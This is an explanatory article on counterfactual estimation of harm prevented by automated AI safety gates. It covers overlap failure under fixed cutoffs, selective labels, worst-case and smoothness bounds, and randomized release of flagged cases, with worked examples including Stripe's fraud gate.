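# Attributing prevented harm to an AI safety gate: counterfactual estimates without overlap

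## What a claim of prevented harm says

An AI safety gate is an automated check that allows or blocks a case before it takes effect. The case can be a request to a chatbot, an action that an AI agent (a language model that operates software on someone's behalf) is about to take, a post, a payment, or the release of a new model. A claim about how much harm a gate has prevented compares what happened with what would have happened if the gate had decided otherwise or been absent. Statisticians call that unobserved alternative the counterfactual.

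Statisticians and epidemiologists have studied such comparisons for decades, mostly for medical treatments and court decisions. Much of their theory also applies to gates. But the standard methods depend on the decision-maker having some discretion, as doctors and judges usually do, and a gate usually applies a fixed rule.

### One blocked request

In an invented example, an AI provider receives 10,000 requests in a week. A classifier gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks every request that scores 0.8 or more. It blocks 200 requests and allows 9,800. The example generously assumes that the provider eventually learns of any harm that follows from a request it allowed.

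One of the 200 requests was for a script that looks for weak points in a company's network, and it scored 0.91. The sender may have been a thief who would have used the script to break in. She may have been the company's own administrator, in which case the block delayed her by an hour and protected nobody. Or she may have been a thief who found a similar script on a public website ten minutes later and broke in anyway. The provider's log entry would be the same in all three cases.

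The usual notation gives every case two potential outcomes. Y(0) is the harm if the gate allows the case, and Y(1) is the harm if the gate blocks it. Harm can be measured in money or injuries, but here it is 1 if a break-in follows and 0 if none does. The thief with no other source has Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, so the block prevented one harm. The administrator has 0 for both outcomes and the thief who went elsewhere has 1 for both, so blocking either of them prevented no harm.

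In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) defined the effect of a cause on a single unit as the difference between the unit's outcome with the cause and its outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." For a blocked request, the unobserved outcome is Y(0), what would have happened if the gate had let the request through.

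Y(1) is easier in principle, but people tend to set it to zero without checking. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on methods for judging decision systems, uses the example of a lender, where the outcome of a refused loan has a known value and drops out of the analysis. Treating the outcome as known is reasonable for loans, because an applicant can't default on a loan that was refused. It is less safe for a refused request, because the sender can reword it or take it to another provider. Harm that a block moves to a later attempt, another route or another provider is called displacement, and Y(1) should include it.

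Prevented harm, then, is the harm that the blocked cases would have done if allowed, minus the harm that they led to anyway:

prevented harm = Σ [Yᵢ(0) − Yᵢ(1)], summed over the blocked cases i.

This sum is the estimand, the quantity being estimated. Some of its terms can be negative. If the administrator needed the script to find a security hole before a thief did, blocking it caused harm, and that harm reduces the sum.

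The definition still leaves open what "allowed" means. Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, and the choice of comparison can greatly change the estimate for a gate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an institution would have done without its predictive system, which is often to use a cruder set of manual rules and seldom to do nothing at all. Without this gate, a provider might have kept last year's keyword filter, and the model behind the gate might have refused the request by itself. In the formula above, Y(0) is the outcome if this gate lets the case through and every other safeguard stays as it is. Someone who compares the gate with no safeguards at all is likely to get a larger number, which can also be correct, but for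 a different comparison.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The gate blocked 200 requests" is a claim about the log and involves no counterfactual. Verifying it takes accurate records and a decision about what counts as one case, since a user who rewords a refused request four times, and is refused each time, produces five blocks.

"The gate lowered total harm by 200" is a much stronger claim than "the gate blocked 200 requests." If harm is counted as 0 or 1 for each request, the first claim requires that all 200 blocked requests would have led to harm if allowed, that none led to harm after the block, and that the blocks had no effect on harm from other requests. For the gate to have lowered total harm by 30, the differences Y(0) − Y(1) only have to add up to 30. This could happen if the gate stopped 30 harms and refused 170 harmless requests, or if it stopped 40 harms and caused 10.

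The claim "The gate prevented this particular harm" is about one request, such as the network script that scored 0.91, and it is true only if that request had Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. Even if the gate lowered harm by 30 across 200 blocks, the script may or may not be among the cases that made up the 30. Holland described the usual statistical way around the fundamental problem as estimating the average effect over many units instead of the effect on one. That average can support a claim about a total, but crediting the gate with a single case takes further assumptions.

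The easiest mistake here is to treat the count of blocks as the total harm prevented, because both claims can use the same number.

### What 1,745 blocks add up to

An audit in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that a count of blocks gives little information. The paper describes a gate for agents that call software tools. Before an agent changes anything, the gate searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the change and scores how reversible the change is, from 0 to 1. It blocks the call if it finds no such sequence or if the score is below 0.80. (High scores here mean the change is more reversible, whereas in the invented example they mean more danger.) The researchers tested six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, then reviewed every block in the runs that used the gate.

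There were 1,745 cases, of which 662 came from the retailer, 569 from the airline and 514 from the telecom company. In 910 cases, the gate found no acceptable way to undo the action. In 833, it classed the action as having an external side effect, a category that covers deliveries, outbound messages and transferring a customer to a human agent. The remaining two exceeded a limit on search depth.

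None of these reasons shows that a blocked action was harmful. A customer's request to return a delivered item is legitimate, even though the return is hard to undo, and returns and exchanges were among the actions the gate blocked most often in the retail tasks. Nobody had labelled whether the blocked actions were harmful or authorized, so Kang and colleagues conclude that the log cannot establish prevented harm. For the same reason, it cannot establish how often the gate blocked actions by mistake.

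Their other results show that counting every block as a prevented harm would rate the gate highest where it seems to have done the most damage to ordinary work. The two largest entries in their list of blocked actions are 150 returns and 103 exchanges, both from GPT-OSS-120B in the retail tasks. For that model and domain, the mean task reward (the benchmark's measure of whether the agent did its job) fell from 0.455 without a gate to 0.213 with it, the largest drop in the comparison. They suggest refusals of legitimate requests as an explanation, which is plausible but not proven.

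Task reward is no substitute for a measure of harm, as the same experiments show. On the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues also ran a stripped-down version of the gate that behaved much like a blanket refusal of every change. With one small model, this version raised the reward by 0.087 over its baseline. The full version, which is designed to tell reversible actions from irreversible ones, raised it by 0.080 over a separate baseline run. The uncertainty intervals overlap and the baselines differ, so these results don't establish which version did better. They also give no evidence that the gate picked out the dangerous actions.

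Better labels for blocked actions would help, but even if every blocked action really did break a rule, the number of blocks would not tell us how many violations the gate prevented. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran the same money-transfer scenarios in a simulated bank with blocking on and with it off. For one model, in one group of scenarios, blocked attempts in the first condition were about twice as common as completed violations in the second. The models were old and the bank was a simplified one, so the ratio should not be generalized. The comparison does show that the number of blocked attempts can differ from the number of violations that would have gone through without blocking.

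### Overlap

Estimating prevented harm requires a value of Y(0) for each blocked case, but we can observe Y(0) only in allowed cases. The natural approach is matching, which estimates Y(0) for each blocked case as the average harm among allowed cases with the same x, where x is everything recorded about a case before the gate's decision.

The plan works only if such cases exist. That condition is overlap, which epidemiologists call positivity:

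P(allowed | x) > 0 for every x found among the blocked cases.

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give a stricter, two-sided version for the average effect over a whole population, in which every kind of case needs some minimum chance of each treatment. Prevented harm concerns only the cases that the gate blocked, so one side is enough. Requests like the network script must sometimes get through, even if the gate never blocks requests for soup recipes.

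The role of overlap is visible in the algebra. Under the right conditions,

E[Y(0) | blocked, x] = E[Y(0) | allowed, x] = E[Y | allowed, x],

where E means an average and Y is the harm that somebody actually observed. The first step assumes that blocked and allowed cases with the same x do not differ in some unmeasured way that bears on harm. The second step says only that the observed harm of an allowed case is its Y(0). Everything on the far right is in the provider's data. When data and stated assumptions fix a quantity to one value in this way, however large the sample, statisticians say that the quantity is identified. But if no case with a given x is ever allowed, the right-hand side is an average over an empty group, and the equation has nothing to offer.

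Now put in the rule from the example. Write s(x) for the risk score and c for the cutoff, here 0.8:

P(allowed | x) = 1 if s(x) < c, and 0 if s(x) ≥ c.

The gate blocks every request that scores 0.8 or higher, so the probability of being allowed through was 0 for all 200 blocked requests. In medicine, overlap often fails for only a small part of the population, which researchers can work around, but with a fixed cutoff it fails for every case in the sum.

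The same problem arose in a study of American courts, despite a randomized trial. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) examines a risk assessment from Dane County, Wisconsin, that adds up points for an arrestee's age, charges and record. A score of four or more triggers a warning of violent crime. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, and the judge saw it in 948 of 1,891 cases. The assessment itself followed fixed rules, so an arrestee with four points was always flagged. The trial could therefore show the effect of giving the judge the assessment, but standard methods could not estimate the effect of a different cutoff.

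Most of those methods are forms of inverse probability weighting. If a gate lets through one in a hundred requests of a certain kind, the analyst gives the one that got through a weight of 100, so that it also stands for the 99 that did not. If the gate has zero probability of letting such a request through, the weight is one divided by zero, which is undefined. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark study of such estimators, describes weighting as "unidentified rather than merely noisy" if past decisions followed a deterministic rule.

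Leaving the score out of x seems to restore overlap, but the allowed and blocked requests are then comparable only if the score is useless for predicting harm once the topic is known. For example, if requests are grouped by topic alone, some requests about network security will have been allowed and others blocked. The classifier scored the blocked ones higher, so if the score still helps predict harm within that topic, the two groups differ in their expected harm and the first step of the algebra fails. It would be odd for the gate's operator to argue that the score is useless within a topic, since the gate uses it to decide which requests to block.

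### A rule is different from a shortage

A gap in the data can also arise by chance, which calls for a different remedy. Zivich and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small table of patients. In one category, all 15 people took the treatment. Perhaps people in that category cannot go without it, or perhaps each has a 1% chance of going without it and none of these 15 did. At that rate, a sample of 15 would contain no untreated person about 86% of the time, so the table is consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing how people come to receive the treatment.

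Clinical guidelines provide clear examples of the first kind. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, notes that patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs. A larger registry of such patients would add more untreated people without improving the comparison.

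The operator of a gate is in a better position than the epidemiologist because she can read the gate's rule. Suppose the gate blocks 200 requests a week. Under the fixed cutoff, she would have 10,400 blocked requests after a year and no outcomes. If the gate instead let through a random one in a thousand of those requests, she would see about ten outcomes in a year. That is a small sample, but it would grow with time.

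Where data are scarce, a statistical model can use neighbouring cases to fill the gap. With a fixed cutoff, there are neighbours on one side only. The analyst can fit a curve to the harm rates of allowed requests at scores up to 0.8 and extend it to 0.91, but the data do not determine which curve to use. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that, in their own problem, many models fit the observed cases equally well but give different estimates for the rest. They therefore use bounds, which cover the whole range of values consistent with the data and stated assumptions.

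Another common remedy is trimming, which drops the cases that have no counterpart and estimates the effect for the rest. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision rules from past data, warns that trimming changes the population under study, which defeats the purpose when the dropped cases are the ones of interest. For a gate with a fixed cutoff, trimming removes all 200 blocked requests, which are the ones the estimate was meant to cover.

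The estimate requires other conditions besides overlap. Blocked and allowed cases with the same x must not differ in unmeasured ways. This assumption is easier to defend for a fully automated gate than for a human reviewer, because the gate's inputs are on record. Blocking one case must also not affect the harm from another. This assumption fails if a blocked user learns from the refusal how to word the next attempt.

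### Selective labels

When overlap fails, the data contain outcomes only for the cases that an earlier decision let through, a situation known as selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their leading example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released him.

D'Amour ran into the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted software to help decide on small loans. Human loan officers had made the past decisions. He could check the software where it was stricter than the officers, because they had made those loans and the repayment records existed. Where it was more lenient, there was no loan and so no record to check. Gates leave the same gap in the evidence. The provider in the example can find out what a lower cutoff would have caught, since requests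 that scored 0.7 went through and their consequences came to light. But it cannot find out what a higher cutoff would have let in, so it learns about the gate's misses and not about its mistaken blocks.

A model trained on the allowed cases can't be relied on to predict what would have happened in the blocked ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* reports that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when everything relevant is measured. Reweighting the allowed cases can't help when none of them resemble the blocked ones, as is the case here.

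When unmeasured information influences the decisions, a model trained on the resulting data can rank cases in the wrong order. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow, using patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days, which means they tended to rank safer patients as being at higher risk. Part of the drop may come from the change of outcome, since nobody knows which untested patients needed the procedure. Another proposed explanation is that doctors test a patient with a normal-looking trace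 when something else worries them, such as the symptoms, so a normal trace can be associated with disease among tested patients.

The same distortion can arise if staff can let cases through the gate on a hunch. A strict cutoff with no overrides removes that source of distortion. The provider may well be right that harm keeps rising with the score, but its 9,800 outcomes support this only below 0.8, and it has no outcomes for cases above that score.

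## What data can show when every flagged case is blocked

In the running example, suppose that 50 of the 9,800 allowed requests led to a break-in, and that the rate was 2% among those scoring just under 0.8. From these records alone, we can conclude only that the gate's 200 blocks prevented between 0 and 200 break-ins. Assumptions about how harm changes with the score can narrow that range a lot, but the estimate then depends on those assumptions being right.

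### Two worlds with the same log

In one possible version of the week, all 200 blocked requests came from administrators, students and other people who would have done no harm with the answer. In another, all 200 came from thieves who had no other source and would have broken in. For simplicity, a block always stops the harm in both versions, so Y(1) is 0 throughout. The allowed requests and their 50 break-ins are also the same in both.

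The gate prevented 0 harms in the first version and 200 in the second. The two logs are identical because the versions differ only in Y(0) for the blocked requests, which nobody observed. Any formula that uses only the log must return the same number in both versions. If it returns 60, it is 60 too high in the first and 140 too low in the second. Any such formula is off by at least 100 in at least one version.

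Waiting for more data doesn't help. After a year of the same traffic, the two versions would differ by 10,400 harms instead of 200. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates statistical problems, which are worst in small samples, from identification problems, which remain even with a sample of unlimited size. He writes that larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers can already make, but new kinds of inference need new knowledge or a new way of collecting data.

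The log is also consistent with a third possibility, that the blocked requests were as dangerous as the average allowed one. Their harm rate would then be about 0.5%, and the gate would have prevented about one harm. Manski shows that without outside information, nobody can reject the hypothesis that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. So the provider can't use the log to refute a critic who thinks the gate's high scores don't indicate extra danger.

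### Worst-case bounds

The range that remains when nobody assumes anything about the missing outcomes goes by the name of Manski bounds, after Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*. To derive it, split the average harm that all requests would do if allowed into an observed part and an unobserved part:

E[Y(0)] = E[Y | allowed] × P(allowed) + E[Y(0) | blocked] × P(blocked).

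In the example, the first product is 50 break-ins out of 10,000 requests, or 0.5%. In the second product, P(blocked) is 2% and the other factor is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1 because harm is either 0 or 1 for each request. So if the gate had allowed everything, between 0.5% and 2.5% of requests would have led to a break-in. The width of this range is the difference between the highest and lowest possible outcomes, multiplied by the share of cases whose outcome is missing.

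A range two percentage points wide is not evidence that the gate works, even though it looks fairly precise and a provider could quote it honestly. What would have happened without the gate is unknown for every blocked request, so the number of harms prevented could be anywhere from 0 to 200.

Even that range holds only if a block always stops the harm. A refusal can also cause harm, so a provider that knows nothing about Y(1) can only give a range from −200 to 200.

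The range also requires a ceiling on the harm from a single case. If the provider measures harm in money and can't name a maximum, the range has no upper end. Manski shows that the data then place no limits on the average, although they can still limit other quantities, such as the median, when enough outcomes are observed. The direct loss from a blocked payment could not have exceeded its amount, but the harm from a break-in at a company network has no such ceiling.

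### Adding assumptions one at a time

Manski recommends first finding out what the data show on their own, then asking how much each further assumption adds. For a gate, the most natural assumption to add is that the average harm from allowing a request never falls as its risk score rises. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, give the bounds that follow from this kind of assumption and note that they apply directly to missing outcomes.

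Allowed requests just below the cutoff led to harm 2% of the time. If the harm rate never falls as the score rises, it is at least 2% at every score above the cutoff, and the 200 blocked requests would have led to at least 200 × 0.02 = 4 harms. The upper bound stays at 200, because lowering it would require outcomes for requests with higher scores than the blocked ones, and the provider has none.

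The assumption is about averages across groups of requests. Manski and Pepper distinguish it from the claim that raising a variable for one individual would raise that individual's outcome. Rewording a harmless request so that it scores 0.9 doesn't make it dangerous, and the bound doesn't depend on it doing so.

I would expect the assumption to hold for a good classifier, but it's easy to think of ways it could fail.

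The highest scores might go mostly to people who paste in textbook attacks to test the gate, while real thieves choose their words carefully and score 0.82. Schubert and colleagues' heart-test models ranked tested patients well but ranked untested patients worse than chance.

The figure of 4 is also uncertain because the 2% is. If the 2% comes from two break-ins among 100 requests, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the true minimum could be less than one harm. Manski and Pepper also warn that bounds computed from a finite sample tend to be narrower than the true ones. An analyst who takes the highest harm rate found in any band of scores will often pick a band where chance raised the rate.

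Lowering the upper end requires a limit on how fast the harm rate can rise with the score. Suppose it rises by at most 0.5 per unit of score, or 5 percentage points for every 0.1. The network script that scored 0.91 then had at most a 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 7.5% chance of leading to harm. If the blocked scores are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, their average is 0.9, so the average harm rate is at most 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 7%, and the gate prevented at most 14 harms.

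| Assumption, added to those above it | Lowest prevented harm | Highest prevented harm |
|---|---|---|
| Each request leads to one harm or none | −200 | 200 |
| A block always stops the harm | 0 | 200 |
| The harm rate never falls as the score rises | 4 | 200 |
| The harm rate rises by at most 0.5 per unit of score | 4 | 14 |

The order of the rows matters less than it may seem. With a slope limit of 0.5 in both directions and no assumption that the harm rate keeps rising, the range would be 0.4 to 14. The slope limit therefore accounts for the upper end, and the assumption of a rising harm rate accounts for most of the lower end.

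The lower end also depends on the second row. If half of the thieves found the script elsewhere and broke in anyway, both ends halve, to 2 and 7. If the provider has no idea what share of them did, the lower end goes back to 0.

### Why the log can't supply the slope

The upper end of 14 depends heavily on the slope limit. It rises to 24 with a limit of 1, 44 with a limit of 2, and 104 with a limit of 5.

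The provider can measure the slope of the harm rate below the cutoff, but that doesn't establish a limit on the slope above it. Suppose the harm rate rises from 1% at a score of 0.6 to 2% at 0.8, a slope of 0.05. Even a limit of 0.5, ten times that slope, could be too low. The harm rate might jump to 90% at 0.85, perhaps because most requests that score so high already contain working attack code. The log wouldn't show this jump because the gate blocks those requests.

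Manski explains that ordinary statistical tests can detect a model's failure in a region with data, but that its failure in a region without data is "inherently not detectable." Only new outcomes from that region could expose it.

Assuming only that the harm rate changes continuously with the score doesn't help either. Continuity means that requests with close enough scores have similar harm rates, but it doesn't determine whether a difference of 0.01 is close enough. The provider needs a number, which has to come from knowledge about requests and the people who send them.

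### Smoothness bounds in practice

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turned this reasoning into a general method. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new decision rule would perform from data collected under an old one. Their first step is to split the value of the new rule into two parts:

ψ = ψ₁ + ψ₂.

The first part, ψ₁, comes from cases where the old rule sometimes took the action in question. Ordinary weighting can estimate it. The second part, ψ₂, comes from cases where the old rule never took that action, and the method gives bounds for it.

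To find the lower bound for a case x with no data, the analyst goes through the cases xⱼ that do have data, takes the estimated average outcome μ̂ for each, and subtracts the most that the outcome could have changed over the distance d between the two cases:

lower bound at x = max over j of [μ̂(xⱼ) − L × d(x, xⱼ)].

For the upper bound, the analyst adds L × d, where L is the slope limit, and takes the smallest result. If outcomes can't go below 0 or above 1, the bounds can't either. Khan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, these bounds approach the tightest the assumptions permit.

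Under a rule that would allow all 10,000 requests, the 9,800 that the gate allowed make up ψ₁ and the 200 it blocked make up ψ₂. The tightest upper bound for each blocked request comes from the requests at the cutoff and is 0.02 + 0.5 × (score − 0.8), as before. If a block always stops the harm, prevented harm is the harm in ψ₂ alone. A very precise estimate of ψ₁ therefore does little to improve the estimate of prevented harm, except by making the 2% at the cutoff more precise.

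Khan and colleagues tested the method on one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009. The site had chosen the featured article at random for each of the 16,628 visits. The researchers discarded some visits to imitate a site that never showed certain articles to users who scored 0.5 or less on one characteristic, which left 10,086. They then estimated what the click rate would be if the site lowered that cutoff to between 0.25 and 0.4. This resembles the question about a gate, except that the discarded visits could be used to check the estimates.

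With L set to 1, the bounds were 73.5% narrower than Manski bounds for a cutoff of 0.25, which was the furthest from the old cutoff, and 91.5% narrower for a cutoff of 0.4. Predictions from a model with no bounds were too high. At larger values of L, the bounds consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the randomized data.

Those reductions are large, but only 16.8% of the data points lacked overlap at a cutoff of 0.25, and only 4.3% at 0.4. For prevented harm, every flagged case lacks overlap because the gate blocks them all. In the request example, the smoothness and monotonicity assumptions together cut the width of the range from 200 harms to 10, a 95% reduction, but the top of the range is still three and a half times the bottom.

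A second test, built from a standard dataset on yeast, produced even narrower bounds. Their average width, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0031 with 1,000 observations and 0.0017 with 3,000. The earlier method of Ben-Michael and colleagues gave 0.0049 and 0.0024. There was little uncertainty in this test because the old rule left out only actions that the new rule would take less than 5% of the time.

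The yeast data also show that logs can rule out some values of L. In a version of the test with the original measurements, limits of 1 and 2 were too strict because slopes in the observed region exceeded them. At 10,000 observations, the bounds for L = 1 could not be computed in any trial. The bounds for L = 2 contained the true value, give or take 0.01, in 9.5% of trials, compared with 98.4% for L = 5 and 99.2% for Manski bounds.

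Data can show that a slope limit L is too low, but not that it is high enough, because the outcome may change much faster where nobody has observed it. Khan and colleagues state that the steepest slope in the data gives only a lower limit on L, and that any choice above it is a judgement about the particular problem.

They advise starting from the conclusion and asking how large L could be before it fails. With a cutoff of 0.3, for example, the Yahoo site could count on a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as L was no more than 0.5. The same approach works on claims about gates. For the gate in the example to have prevented 50 harms, the harm rate would have to climb by at least 2.3 per unit of score somewhere above the cutoff, which is 46 times the slope of 0.05 measured below it. That could be right, but anyone who claims it should explain why the slope would change so much just where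 the gate starts blocking.

The scale of the score also matters. If the provider squared every score, the requests would stay in the same order and the lower end would stay at 4. But a slope limit of 0.5 per unit of *squared* score would raise the upper end from 14 to about 21, even though the requests themselves had not changed. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend using knowledge of the subject to choose the measure of distance. They also warn that bounds can become very loose when each case has many features, since most cases are then far apart. A gate that reads free text may well have this problem unless the analyst reduces each request to a few numbers.

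### What a model predicts beyond the cutoff

A more common approach is to train a model on the 9,800 allowed requests, apply it to the 200 blocked ones and add up the predictions. With a harm rate of 1% at a score of 0.6 and 2% at 0.8, a straight line predicts an average rate of 2.5% for the blocked requests, or 5 prevented harms. A logistic curve, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, gives just under 6. A decision tree that uses only the score assigns every request above 0.8 the average harm rate of the highest-scoring group of allowed requests, which gives about 4.

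The close agreement is weak evidence because all three models extrapolate from the pattern below 0.8, and none was fitted to any outcomes above it. Adding more models of the same kind could produce more estimates near 5 without strengthening the evidence.

A confidence interval doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the straight line is correct all the way to 1. Suppose the line gives a 95% interval of 3 to 7 harms. That range describes how much the estimate would vary if the provider drew a fresh sample of allowed requests. With 100 times as many allowed requests, the interval for one week's blocks would shrink to about 4.8 to 5.2, but it would still depend on the same assumption.

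If the harm rate actually follows the line up to 0.9 and then jumps to 50%, the gate prevented about 52 harms. The interval is still 4.8 to 5.2, so the extra data have narrowed it around a wrong estimate.

More elaborate estimators have the same problem. "Doubly robust" methods combine weighting with a model, so that each can correct for errors in the other. *DOLCE* explains that where overlap fails, the bias of these methods depends on the model's error for the actions that the old rule never took. The paper proposes looking for overlap in earlier information about the same user. For instance, a provider could group requests by what each user asked last week. Among users with similar histories, the gate will have allowed some of this week's requests and blocked others, even though it never allowed one that scored 0.91.

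The method instead assumes that, for a given user history and gate decision, the model's error is the same whatever the current request. For the gate, the model would have to be as wrong about the harm from allowing a request scored 0.91 as it is about one scored 0.3 from a user with the same history. That may be more believable than assuming the model is perfectly accurate, but the provider can't check it because it has no outcomes at 0.91.

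Manski thought incentives made such problems worse. Scientists reward strong new findings and the public wants simple answers, so researchers are tempted to assume more than they can defend. A company reporting on its own safety gate has at least as much reason to choose a convenient curve.

### Changing the question

When overlap is missing, some analysts estimate a different quantity. Trimming would leave no blocked requests to study, but a less drastic option is to estimate what would happen under a slightly looser gate.

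Moving the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.85 would let through 50 of the 200 requests. These would lead to between 1 and 1.6 harms under the assumptions in the table. The range is narrow because these requests are close to ones with known outcomes. The Yahoo bounds also tightened as the new cutoff approached the old one. An estimate exactly at the cutoff needs even weaker assumptions but covers fewer requests.

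Studying the looser gate may make sense if the provider is deciding whether to relax its rule. But the resulting estimate leaves out the 150 requests that scored 0.85 or more, which account for most of the prevented harm if the score tracks harm. Multiplying the estimate by four to cover all 200 requests would reintroduce the extrapolation that studying the looser gate was meant to avoid.

A stricter gate is easier to evaluate, because the provider already has the outcomes of the additional cases it would block. But this only estimates the value of those additional blocks, which could be much smaller than the value of the blocks already made.

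In 2019 the statistician Edward Kennedy proposed estimating what would happen if every case's *odds* of a given treatment were multiplied by the same factor, which doesn't require overlap. If a reviewer lets through 10% of one kind of request, doubling the odds raises that to about 18%. This works well for human reviewers with some discretion. But if a fixed rule always blocks a request, its odds of being let through are zero, and doubling them leaves them at zero. The estimated effect on the 200 blocked requests is therefore zero, which is correct but doesn't help the provider learn what would have happened if those requests had been let through.

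### Comparing two gates

Even without the missing outcomes, researchers can still usefully ask whether a different gate would make fewer mistakes. In a preliminary draft, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study a version of this question for algorithms that affect two groups of people. They ask whether another algorithm could be more accurate for both groups without being less fair.

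One approach begins with no assumption about why some outcomes are missing. It fills in each missing outcome in the existing algorithm's favour, as though that algorithm had decided the case correctly. If a rival algorithm still makes fewer errors, it would make fewer whatever the missing outcomes really were.

Suppose a new gate would allow 10 of the 200 requests that the old one blocked, and block 40 that the old one allowed. Of those 40, 30 led to break-ins. If each missed harm and each mistaken block counts as one error, the new gate makes 20 fewer errors on those 40 requests, because it avoids 30 missed harms and adds 10 mistaken blocks. The outcomes of the 10 requests it would newly allow are unknown. If all 10 are harmful, the new gate still makes 10 fewer errors overall, and if all 10 are harmless, it makes 30 fewer. The provider can therefore prefer the new gate on this measure without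 knowing how much harm either gate prevents.

The paper's formal results require more assumptions than this arithmetic does. Even the bounds require that both harmful and harmless outcomes sometimes appear in the data for every kind of case, so they don't apply to a gate that always blocks above 0.8. To get a single estimate instead of a range, Liu, Molinari and Velez also assume overlap and no unmeasured differences between cases with and without outcomes, the same two conditions that matching needs.

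A fixed cutoff meets the first condition because the recorded score determines every decision, but it doesn't meet the second. To meet both, the gate would have to let some requests like the network script through at random.

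## Experiments that let some flagged cases through

With a fixed cutoff, the provider in the running example never learns what a request that scores 0.91 would lead to if allowed. Suppose instead that the gate still flags every request that scores 0.8 or more, but lets a random 5% of them through. The network script now has a 5% chance of getting through instead of none, so overlap holds. Because the released requests are chosen at random, they have the same expected harm if allowed as the blocked ones, even if the senders differ in ways the provider never recorded.

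The gate flags 10,400 requests in a year, so it would release about 520. If 26 of those led to break-ins, the harm rate would be 5%, and the 9,880 requests that stayed blocked would have led to about 494 break-ins (95% confidence interval roughly 300 to 700). The interval is still wide, but it would narrow around the right answer as more requests were released. The estimate also doesn't require a guess about how steeply harm rises above the cutoff.

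For simplicity, the calculation still assumes that a block always stops the harm. Releasing some flagged cases at random lets the provider observe Y(0), but the provider still has to account for displacement separately.

The estimate also has a price, which is the 26 break-ins that the gate could have stopped.

### Stripe's fraud gate

When a payment company lets a flagged charge through, the harm is usually only financial. Stripe, which handles online payments for other businesses, scores each charge for the risk that the cardholder will later dispute it as fraud, and blocks those with high scores. Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, explained in his talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018) how the company learns about the charges it blocks.

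His simplest version releases 5% of flagged charges, whatever their score. In his invented example, the gate flags 100,000 of a million charges and releases 5,000 of those, of which 4,000 are fraudulent. Each released charge stands for 20 flagged ones, so about 80,000 of the flagged charges are fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds scored too low for the gate to flag. The gate's rule therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

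The blocks prevented about 76,000 frauds, because the total of 80,000 includes the 4,000 that the experiment let through.

Manapat preferred a release probability that falls as the score rises. He imagined a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month. Releasing a charge just above the cutoff is informative because the charge could easily be legitimate, while releasing one with the highest score usually just lets through another fraud. Stripe might therefore release many charges just above the cutoff and only one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the top. The system must record each charge's release probability, because the analyst later weights every allowed charge by 1 divided by that probability.

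He worked through a small table of allowed charges, for a gate with a cutoff of 50:

| Score | Probability of being allowed | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Fraud |

Precision is the share of flagged charges that are fraudulent. The two flagged charges have a total weight of 4 + 5 = 9, and the fraudulent one has a weight of 5, so the weighted precision is 5/9. Recall is the share of all fraud that the gate flags. The two frauds have a total weight of 1 + 5 = 6, and the flagged one has a weight of 5, so the weighted recall is 5/6. Without weights, both figures would be 1/2.

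Analysts can also use the same four rows to evaluate cutoffs that Stripe never used. At a cutoff of 40, precision would be 6/10 and recall would be 1. At 62, precision would be 1 and recall would stay at 5/6. An ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that somebody ran, but one set of released charges can be used to test any number of new rules.

To get from this table to prevented harm, subtract the releases. The fraud that scored 65 has a weight of 5 because it stands for itself and for four similar charges that stayed blocked. The estimate is therefore four frauds stopped. In general, if pᵢ is the probability of release,

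estimated harm in the blocked cases = Σ (1/pᵢ − 1) × Yᵢ, summed over the released cases i.

Subtracting whatever harm followed the blocks anyway gives prevented harm.

### Why rare releases give noisy totals

When Stripe first plotted its precision and recall over rolling 90-day windows, the estimates jumped around. Manapat traced the jumps to single charges. If the gate lets through one in 10,000 charges with a score of 100, each charge it lets through has a weight of 10,000, so the estimates jump when one enters or leaves the window.

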